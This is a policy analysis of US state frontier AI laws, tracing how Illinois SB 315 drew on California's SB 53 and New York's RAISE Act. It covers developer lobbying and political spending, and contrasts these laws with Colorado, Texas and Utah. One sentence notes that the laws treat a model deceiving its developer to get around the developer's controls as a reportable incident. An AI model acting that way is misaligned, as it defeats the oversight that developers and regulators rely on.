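Illinois senators had several frontier AI bills to choose from in early 2026. Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February. It would have protected developers from civil liability for catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage (PPC Land, 2026), as long as the developers met some basic transparency requirements. OpenAI publicly supported it in April. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which also covered harm to children from chatbots (Fortune, 2026).

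A third bill, SB 3312, came from Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who later sponsored the law, SB 315. The official summaries suggest that most of the law's text came from SB 3312. That bill has the same title as the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and uses California's terms "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, 2026). It also requires a state technology department to review the definitions, as California's law does. SB 3261 used different terms and required a "public safety and child protection plan" (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). The newsletter Transformer, quoted on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), traced the law to SB 3261, perhaps because Anthropic and others who had supported that bill later moved to SB 315.

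SB 3261 resembles Fiefia's failed bill in Utah, which would have required large developers to have a public safety plan, and a child protection plan for widely used chatbots that children could access. Both bills were before legislatures in February 2026, so they probably share a draft, whoever wrote it. If so, a second template was circulating, and it failed in both states.

The winning version appeared on 13 May, when senators announced SB 315 as part of a package of eight bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* kept an existing bill's number and replaced everything after the enacting clause. That week OpenAI told the senate in writing that it did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. It said it had testified for SB 3444 because the bill helped to align the states, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement. OpenAI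 and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

The main witnesses and lobbyists took these positions, mostly as Shaw Local and NPR Illinois reported them.

| Organisation | Position | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Project | For | Three leading developers report that their own models could help someone build a biological weapon |
| OpenAI | For | Illinois, California and New York can together set a national direction |
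| Anthropic | For | Enforceable accountability matters more as models become more powerful |
| TechNet | Against the audit | Auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards |
| American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups | Against the audit | Audits are expensive, and California and New York don't require them |

The start-ups' complaint about cost was weak because the audit applies only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, answered that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI. He also objected that three states were supposed to follow the same framework, which is close to Lehane's argument for matching laws. OpenAI nevertheless supported the version that made the laws differ.

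Nobody could point to an established profession of AI safety auditors. One opponent told a House committee that the bill required companies to hire "auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026). The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said the bill didn't seem to stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Amendments then set out who could conduct audits and what they should include, protected companies' confidential information, and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. The state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had asked for these changes. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits.

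The Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, two weeks after the announcement. Edly-Allen's earlier bill went back to a committee the day after the Senate vote.

It is less certain who first gave Edly-Allen the California text. The Secure AI Project is the best-documented link, since it sponsored the California law and helped shape the Illinois one. The audit has a different origin. Transformer reported that New York's original RAISE bill included one but lost it because of industry opposition, so Illinois legislators revived a provision that had failed in New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also reports that advocates had pushed for an audit in the earlier laws.

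### What a company's endorsement shows

Some critics treat a developer's support as a sign that a law is weak. Politico describes the California and New York laws as largely reflecting OpenAI's preferences, with few penalties and little new liability. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed. He said it had also pressed Hochul to bring New York's law close to California's. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

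The companies' defenders could reply that states don't pass frontier AI laws that the developers oppose. Five bills offer some evidence on both claims.

| Bill | Developers' position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI opposed it | Newsom vetoed it |
| New York's RAISE bill, as first passed (2025) | OpenAI wanted it closer to California's law | Hochul had it rewritten on those lines |
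| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it | Newsom signed it |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | OpenAI supported it, then rejected the liability shield | It did not pass in the spring session |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Pritzker signed it |

A developer's endorsement isn't enough to pass a bill, since OpenAI supported SB 3444 and it failed. Developers also don't always support the weakest bill. The one with the most developer support became the only law that requires an annual audit. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits and said he was pleasantly surprised.

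An endorsement means only that a company prefers the bill to what it expects to happen otherwise. Lehane told Politico that heavily Democratic states were always going to regulate, and the only question was how. If OpenAI expected a stricter law in Illinois, it could reasonably support a bill that was still demanding. In Tennessee or Georgia, where the alternative may be no law at all, an endorsement would be better evidence that the law places little burden on the company. It could also mean, as Vogel's argument suggests, that the company wants its rivals to face the same rules.

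The table better supports the view that opposition blocks these laws, though the evidence comes from two governors. Lehane said OpenAI had its greatest success through the governors' offices because Newsom and Hochul worried about losing the industry's business. Newsom's spokeswoman denied that any one company had shaped his decisions. In Illinois the companies' support probably mattered less. Governor JB Pritzker was eager to sign, and at the ceremony he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests". But OpenAI's and Anthropic's backing made it harder for opponents to claim that the law would drive AI companies away, and most Republicans voted for it.

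The companies' support for these laws may still limit later ones. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that the real question was whether such laws lead to stronger ones or lock in a modest standard. The companies' positions leave this unclear, because OpenAI has supported matching laws and then supported going beyond them.

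### Money in state politics

Some of the same people also pay for campaigns against state regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm a16z both help fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The network wants a national framework that overrides state rules, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). Stan argues that this is compatible with reverse federalism if OpenAI's main concern is who writes the rules. But Brockman gave the money personally, so the network's aims are not necessarily OpenAI's.

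By May 2026 Leading the Future had spent well over $1 million to keep Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress, and super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for California's legislature. Lehane had earlier set up Fairshake, a super PAC that helped the cryptocurrency industry defeat its critics in the 2024 elections (Lapowsky, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*). Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

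Spending against Bores could warn legislators in other states not to sponsor a similar bill. It evidently didn't deter legislators in Illinois, where the two chambers passed SB 315 by a combined 162 votes to 5 while the campaign against him was under way. But a sponsor is a much easier target than one of 162 supporters, and a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record of it. Fiefia's experience is mildly encouraging for sponsors. In June 2026, four months after the White House called his bill unfixable, he beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have had little interest in his views on AI.

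## From California to New York to Illinois, clause by clause

The Illinois law of 2026 derives from a California bill that failed. Between that failure and the Illinois signing, one governor vetoed a strict bill, another had one rewritten, and drafters in three states reused one another's sentences. Much of this history is visible in the statutes, which are sometimes more reliable than the press coverage.

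### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

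The expert group he turned to published its final report in June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group recommended public disclosure by developers, outside evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The findings that open SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, credit the group and endorse disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The law does not require outside evaluation, but large developers must explain how they approach it and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model.

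Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as only a statement of intent to legislate. In late February he added whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, and that summer he added the safety framework and incident reports. The senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

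SB 53 still uses the size of the training run to decide which models to cover, an approach Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, though it requires a yearly review of the threshold. Its findings also acknowledge that smaller developers may need a law later. But it drops SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and an audit, and its ban on risky releases, which suggests that those duties troubled Newsom more than the threshold did.

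### New York's first text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, the same month that California's experts reported. The senate vote was nearly unanimous, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the tallies as 58 to 1 in the senate and 119 to 22 in the assembly. Two of the senate sponsors, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were Republicans.

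The bill closely resembled SB 1047. It used the same terms, "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol", and the same figures of 10²⁶ operations, $100 million and 72 hours. It also included SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* described the ban as applying when the developer itself judged the risk unreasonable. The bill's text has no such condition, so a court could have overruled the developer.

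Press accounts give different thresholds for critical harm because they describe different versions of the bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, sets the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended act lowers the number of people to more than 50 and keeps the $1 billion.

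The passed bill does not require audits either. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* lists third-party audits among its requirements, and the bill tracker LegiPlex mentions annual independent audits, but the passed text requires only that developers review their own protocols each year. These accounts probably describe an earlier version, since the passed text is the bill's second amended printing. That would also fit the newsletter Transformer's report that New York dropped an audit requirement under industry pressure.

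### Hochul's bargain

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it early in the next session, through what is called a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators introduced the amendment, S.8828, on 6 January 2026. It passed its second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley.

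The first text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. On paper, New York therefore seems to have had the strictest frontier AI law in the country for eight days.

The findings that open New York's S.8828 copy several of California's almost word for word. One California finding calls for more transparency "but" says that collective safety will depend on developers taking care, and New York's version replaces the "but" with "and".

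A mistake in New York's text is even better evidence of copying. California puts the duty to submit summaries of internal risk assessments in its transparency section, and a later clause that keeps those summaries confidential refers back to that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section, but its confidentiality clause, in the State Senate's text, still refers to the transparency section. The most likely explanation is that someone converted California's section numbers and forgot that the duty had moved.

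### What survived in New York

The next table compares the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 with the amended act. "Copied" means the amended act repeats the substance of a clause. The table omits boilerplate, such as the clause that keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part.

| Clause in the 2025 bill | In the amended act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write, implement and publish a safety document | Same duty, new name | Copied |
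| Review the document every year | Same | Copied |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Same | Copied |
| $1 billion damage threshold | Same figure | Copied |
| Applies only to models with a link to New York | Same | Copied |
| Exempts academic research | Same, for New York institutions | Copied |
| No private right of action | Same | Copied |
| Covers only models that cost over $100 million to train | No cost test | Strengthened |
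| Critical harm starts at 100 casualties | More than 50 | Strengthened |
| Publish important changes to the safety document | Within 30 days, with reasons | Strengthened |
| No knowingly false statements in required documents | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith | Strengthened |
| Main duties begin at $100 million spent on training | At $500 million of annual revenue | Weakened |
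| Document must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Document must describe how the developer handles ten topics | Weakened |
| Keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years after | For five years | Weakened |
| Stolen models and failed safety controls count as incidents | Mostly only if someone is hurt | Weakened |
| Penalties of up to $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
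| Covers cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model | None | Dropped |
| Buyer of a model takes on the developer's duties | None | Dropped |
| Officials can see an almost unredacted safety document | None | Dropped |
| Keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | None | Dropped |
| Put appropriate safeguards in place against unreasonable risk | None | Dropped |
| No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | Dropped |
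| Courts can order a developer to comply | None | Dropped |

The amended act copied seven of the 23 clauses, strengthened four, weakened five and dropped seven. These totals depend partly on how one divides the text, and they count every clause equally, although the ban on risky releases mattered far more than the rule about buyers. Five of the seven dropped clauses would have let officials, courts or other outsiders check or overrule a developer's safety decisions, which none of the four strengthened clauses does.

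New York's amendments changed which incidents developers must report but kept the 72-hour deadline. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model from its developer's servers and nothing else happens for six months. Under the original text, the developer would probably have had to report the theft as evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophe follows. The California and Illinois laws have the same gap. The only listed event that counts before anyone is harmed is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

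The amendment also added provisions that New York's first bill lacked. Five came from California's law: a transparency report with each new model, summaries of the risks from internal use, a warning within 24 hours when danger is imminent, a yearly public report on incidents, and the option of following an equivalent federal reporting rule. New York added two of its own: an office with the power to write rules and a disclosure statement that large developers must file to operate in the state. The office can consider requiring more, including information after an incident, so it could restore, without another vote by the legislature, a little of what the amendment removed.

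An early version of the RAISE bill included whistleblower protections, but they were dropped before the legislature passed the bill, so the amendment did not remove them.

### The four texts side by side

The table shows the bill New York first passed and the three laws, in the order legislators or governors settled their texts.

| | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) | SB 315 (July 2026) |
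|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost; some cheaper imitations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Catastrophe | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion, in one incident | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
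| Framework | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in SB 53, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 if imminent | 72 hours; 24 if imminent |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | None | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees | As in New York |
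| Outside audit | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | None | Protected; can recover legal fees | None | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reports go to | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
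| In force | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

In all three enacted laws, the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the laws sets a fine for failing to do so, which makes extending the duty to them less strict than it looks.

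The words "in detail" in New York's law could matter in court. A developer whose framework says only that it "consults outside experts where appropriate" has arguably described its approach, as California requires, but has hardly described it in detail. A developer will probably use one document for all the states, so it has a reason to meet New York's standard.

### What Illinois took from each

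The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly draws on both the California and New York laws, often in the same section. Most of its definitions don't show which law Illinois used, because California and New York share them. The two exceptions are "person", which Illinois defines almost exactly as New York does and California's frontier chapter doesn't define, and "covered employee", which comes from California's whistleblower chapter. Small differences elsewhere give more evidence of which law Illinois followed.

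| Part of SB 315 | Closest source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | California | Developers describe how they "approach" the ten topics |
| Whistleblower protection | California | The same duties in the same order |
| Incident deadline | New York | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Penalties | New York | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Disclosure statement and fees | New York | Much of it word for word, but with yearly renewal instead of every two years |
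| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Both | The developer has "specified" it (California) and the agency has "agreed upon" it (New York) |
| Keeping audit reports | New York's first text | For as long as a model is "deployed plus 5 years" |
| Machine-readable safety summaries | Neither | New in Illinois |

Illinois's clause on keeping audit reports borrows a phrase that New York dropped when it rewrote its law. This supports Transformer's account that Illinois revived an audit requirement from an early RAISE draft. SB 3312, an earlier Illinois bill with the same title as SB 315, also proposed a public computing consortium called ILCompute, according to the Illinois General Assembly's summary. The consortium was clearly modeled on CalCompute, and SB 315 left it out.

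Law firms' comparisons of these laws are useful but not always right. California and Illinois both require an anonymous internal channel for employees, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, but Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois went beyond California by requiring them. Illinois left out some of California's protections. In California, an employee who sues over retaliation can recover legal fees, and once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Illinois's SB 315 has neither rule, though the state's general Whistleblower Act may provide some of the same protection.

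A developer that follows an approved federal rule satisfies the whole act in Illinois, but only the duty to report incidents in California and New York. To qualify in Illinois, the federal rule must also require outside audits, a condition that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes is missing from the other two laws.

The Illinois act went from announcement to final passage in two weeks, which left some drafting problems. The public-records exemption for employees' reports cites the wrong section of the act. Large developers must also summarise the risk assessments made under their frameworks from January 2027, a year before Illinois requires them to have a framework. This will make little difference to companies that already publish one for California.

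Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 24 January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. That date belongs to an unrelated bill whose number senators reused in May 2026. An event-history data set built from such records would make Illinois seem to have acted earlier than it did. The signing date is clearer than KPMG and Latham & Watkins made it seem, because Capitol News Illinois, in the Springfield Business Journal, reported from the ceremony on 6 July.

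### Why a governor's signature made the texts alike

A governor's veto power also gives her influence over a bill's content. Suppose we score laws by strictness, with 0 for no law, 4 for SB 53 and 10 for the RAISE Act as passed. If the governor's ideal score is 4, the bill is six points from her ideal and having no law is four points from it, so she would rather veto the bill. Legislators who want a 10 would still take a 4 over nothing. Both sides prefer any law scoring between 0 and 8 to a veto, and the governor can hold out for one close to 4.

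If her ideal were 6, her veto threat would not be credible. Having no law would be six points from her ideal and the strict bill only four, so legislators could send her the strict bill and expect her to sign it.

This fits New York fairly well. The final law was close to SB 53, but slightly stricter on the deadline and penalties. By Longterm Wiki's tallies, both chambers had passed the bill with the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but New York's legislature hardly ever overrides one. SB 53 also gave Hochul something specific to ask for, which another Democratic governor had just signed and the large developers could accept. Without it, she might have asked for changes to individual clauses, and New York's law would probably have kept its own vocabulary.

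The process in California was similar but slower. Legislators learned from Newsom's 2024 veto what he would not sign, and a year later they passed a bill he accepted. Both governors moved the text away from judging models and towards disclosure.

The veto explains much less about Illinois. Pritzker was willing to sign a law stricter than either of the others, and he signed the bill as the legislature passed it. The texts converged during drafting, because Edly-Allen and her allies started from wording that two governors had already accepted. Legislators in a fourth state could start from the same wording whatever their governor thinks of AI, but the governor will decide how much they can add.

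### Bills that have not become law

When California acted in 2025, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that other states were considering similar bills on frontier models. By late October 2026, only three states had such laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

| Bill | What happened |
|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in mid-2026 and not among the enacted laws in October; lapses at the end of December unless it passes |
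| Massachusetts S.2630 | Pending in mid-2026 and not among the enacted laws in October; lapses when a new legislature meets in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Failed in 2026 after the White House opposed it |
| Illinois SB 3261, SB 3312 and SB 3444 | Did not pass; senators advanced SB 315 instead |
| Illinois HB 4705 | Did not pass; its sponsor, Daniel Didech, took SB 315 through the House |

The Massachusetts bill has little time left. The legislature's formal sessions ended on 31 July, and a single objection is usually enough to stop a bill in the informal sessions that follow. In Michigan, HB 4668 has a Republican sponsor, Sarah Lightner, in a House that Republicans control.

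HB 4705 belongs to the same family as SB 3261 and the Utah bill. These bills cover more harms than California's text. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, HB 4705 would have required a public safety and child protection plan from frontier developers and large chatbot providers, and third-party audits of the largest developers.

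### Whether three states amount to spread

Three adoptions in just over nine months is quick. After California passed its privacy law in 2018, almost three years went by before a second state followed. But an early count can be a poor guide to later adoption. Two states passed election deepfake laws in 2019, and no others did for the next three years.

Counting states also overstates California's influence. New York took California's wording but had already voted to legislate, so Illinois is the only state that clearly followed California in both its wording and its decision to legislate. These two cases are good evidence that state laws are converging, but they offer little evidence that the laws spread from one state to another.

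Party control is the other reason for caution. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states. Most Republican legislators voted for the New York and Illinois bills, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on California's and New York's laws. But a minority party gives up little by voting for a bill that will pass anyway, so these votes don't show that a Republican majority would bring such a bill to the floor while a Republican White House opposes state rules. No Republican-controlled chamber has passed California's text, and until one does, the three laws show only that it can spread among large states run by Democrats.

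## The lighter laws of Texas and Utah, and Colorado's retreat

Two Republican-led states, Utah in March 2024 and Texas in June 2025, have passed broad AI laws, but neither copied California's. Both laws put much lighter duties on companies than the one Colorado passed in May 2024, which would have made businesses guard against discrimination by AI systems. Colorado replaced that law in 2026 before it took effect. All three states mainly regulate what companies and officials do with AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than how developers manage the risks of the most powerful models.

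### What Colorado first required

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had worked on it with legislators from other states. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education or health care. It required developers of these systems and the businesses that use them, known as deployers, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This included disparate impact, where a system applies the same rule to everyone but produces worse results for one group, even if nobody intended it.

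Suppose a retailer uses software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, and the software ranks women lower because it was trained on records of mostly male hires. Colorado's 2024 law would have required the retailer to run a risk management programme, assess the software every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered the discrimination.

### From delay to repeal

KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that Polis warned when he signed the law that it could hold back innovation and competition. Five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, later pressed the legislature to delay it. Legislators could not agree on substantive changes in 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025), so they only postponed the law in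 a special session that August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs SB 24-205, due to take effect on 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs a delay to 30 June 2026 |
| March 2026 | A working group that Polis convened proposes a replacement |
| 9 April 2026 | Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sues |
| 24 April 2026 | The Justice Department moves to join the lawsuit |
| 27 April 2026 | A magistrate judge orders a pause in enforcement |
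| 1 May 2026 | Legislators introduce the replacement, SB 26-189 |
| 9 May 2026 | The House passes it by 57 to 6 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs it, to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

xAI argued that the law imposed onerous requirements nationwide and violated its constitutional rights. Justice Department (2026) lawyers argued that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law. Trump's December 2025 executive order had told it to look for such cases.

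Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that the department also attacked the law's disclosure rules as compelled speech. Developers could raise the same objection to SB 53.

Both sides asked for the order of 27 April, and the judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, so the order was not a defeat for the state. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

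The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal but did not cause it. Polis's working group had published its proposal the month before xAI sued, and the state's leading Democrats had wanted changes for at least a year. Rodriguez himself sponsored both the delay and the replacement.

### What replaced it

SB 26-189 covers automated tools that "materially influence" the same kinds of decision. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the duties the bill removed: reasonable care to prevent discrimination, the risk management programme, the yearly assessment and the report to the attorney general. The bill also removed the 2024 law's defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations.

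Under the new law, the retailer in the example must tell applicants that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent public notice. It has 30 days to explain a rejection and the software's part in it. A rejected applicant can correct false information about herself and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

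But the act doesn't require the retailer to check whether the software ranks women lower in general, and a woman it ranked 60th would have little reason to suspect that it does. She could still sue under the state's ordinary discrimination law, and the new act requires courts to divide liability between the retailer and the software's developer according to fault.

Colorado gave up every duty that would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its results, which is a fair description only of the individual rights. The 2024 law already had versions of those rights, and the new law explains in more detail what a human review involves.

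Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation.

Businesses kept fighting after the repeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the attorney general's draft rules went beyond the statute and asked for at least a year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026, which gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine had expected that deadline to fall in June. So the attorney general might be unable to enforce the new law when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

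### Texas's first draft and final law

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed the first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) in December 2024. Its main duty repeated Colorado's almost word for word, and it took several of its banned uses from the European Union's AI Act. AGORA's copy, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), went beyond Colorado's law in places, for instance by putting duties on distributors as well as developers and deployers.

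Capriglione then filed a much lighter bill, HB 149, on 14 March 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). The next table compares the first draft with the enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*.

| | First draft (HB 1709) | Enacted law (HB 149) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to protect consumers from it | Ban on AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
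| Assessments | Yearly, for each high-risk system | None |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Companies with high-risk systems | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Appeals | Consumers can appeal some harmful decisions and get an explanation | None |
| AI that makes child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes | Banned if the system is capable of it | Banned if that is the developer's or distributor's sole intent |
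| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fine for an ordinary violation left unfixed | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Fine for a violation that can't be fixed | $80,000 to $200,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Testing sandbox | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months |

The most important change was to make liability depend on intent. If the retailer's software ranked women lower, the Texas attorney general would have to prove that someone developed or deployed it in order to discriminate. Under the enacted law, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Intent is hard to prove when a model has picked up a pattern from old data that nobody examined.

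A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing or from a user's feedback. The attorney general can't sue if the company fixes the problem within 60 days of his notice and confirms this in writing. Individuals can't sue under the act.

TRAIGA is light mainly because it bans so little, but its penalties can be substantial for a company that ignores the notice. A continuing violation costs between $2,000 and $40,000 a day, so 30 days could cost up to $1.2 million, more than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The attorney general can also demand information about a system's training data, known limitations and safeguards after a single consumer complaint.

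The sandbox lets a company test an AI system without a licence that state law would otherwise require. The state's Department of Information Resources and any agency that normally regulates the business must both approve the test. During the test, officials can't punish the company for breaking a rule they have waived, but they can't waive TRAIGA's own bans. The company reports every quarter on how the system performs, how it reduces risks and what users think. The department reports to the legislature each year and can suggest changes to the law. A seven-member council also advises the legislature but, unlike the council in the first draft, can't make binding rules.

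The House passed HB 149 by 146 to 3, the Senate amended it and passed it by 31 to 0, and the House approved the final text by 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In a signing statement published with *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he noted that future federal law was uncertain and told agencies to protect the state's federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules.

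### Utah's office and its agreements

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act was introduced by Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who had earlier introduced the state's privacy law. Under the act, a company can't excuse a deceptive statement to a customer by blaming the chatbot that made it. The act also created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "learning laboratory" to study AI products and recommend rules for them.

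A company in the laboratory can ask for a regulatory mitigation agreement. The company, the office and any other agency involved negotiate who may use the product, what safeguards it needs and what the company must report. In return, the state can reduce fines or give the company time to correct a violation before fining it. Texas instead lets a company in its sandbox test a product without the usual licence, and the statute sets most of the terms.

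The first agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Utah requires therapists to have a licence, so a chatbot that provided therapy could have broken the law. In January 2026 the state announced another agreement, with Doctronic, whose AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the trial excludes controlled drugs such as opioids.

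Agreements like these can show whether a product makes obvious mistakes under supervision. They are weaker evidence about the effects of giving every company the same freedom, because the participating companies volunteered and know that officials are watching. The office chose mental health as the laboratory's first subject, and that work led the legislature to pass a law in 2025 that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data.

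### Utah's frontier bill

In 2026 Doug Fiefia, the Republican who co-chairs Future Caucus's AI task force, tried to add a frontier law. His bill, HB 286, used SB 53's thresholds and its 15-day limit for reporting safety incidents. It would have sent the reports to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

The bill went further than SB 53 on children. It would have required a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, Broadband Breakfast reported.

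A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to Cullimore, by then the Senate majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter is strong evidence that federal opposition contributed to the bill's failure, but it doesn't show how the Senate would have voted otherwise.
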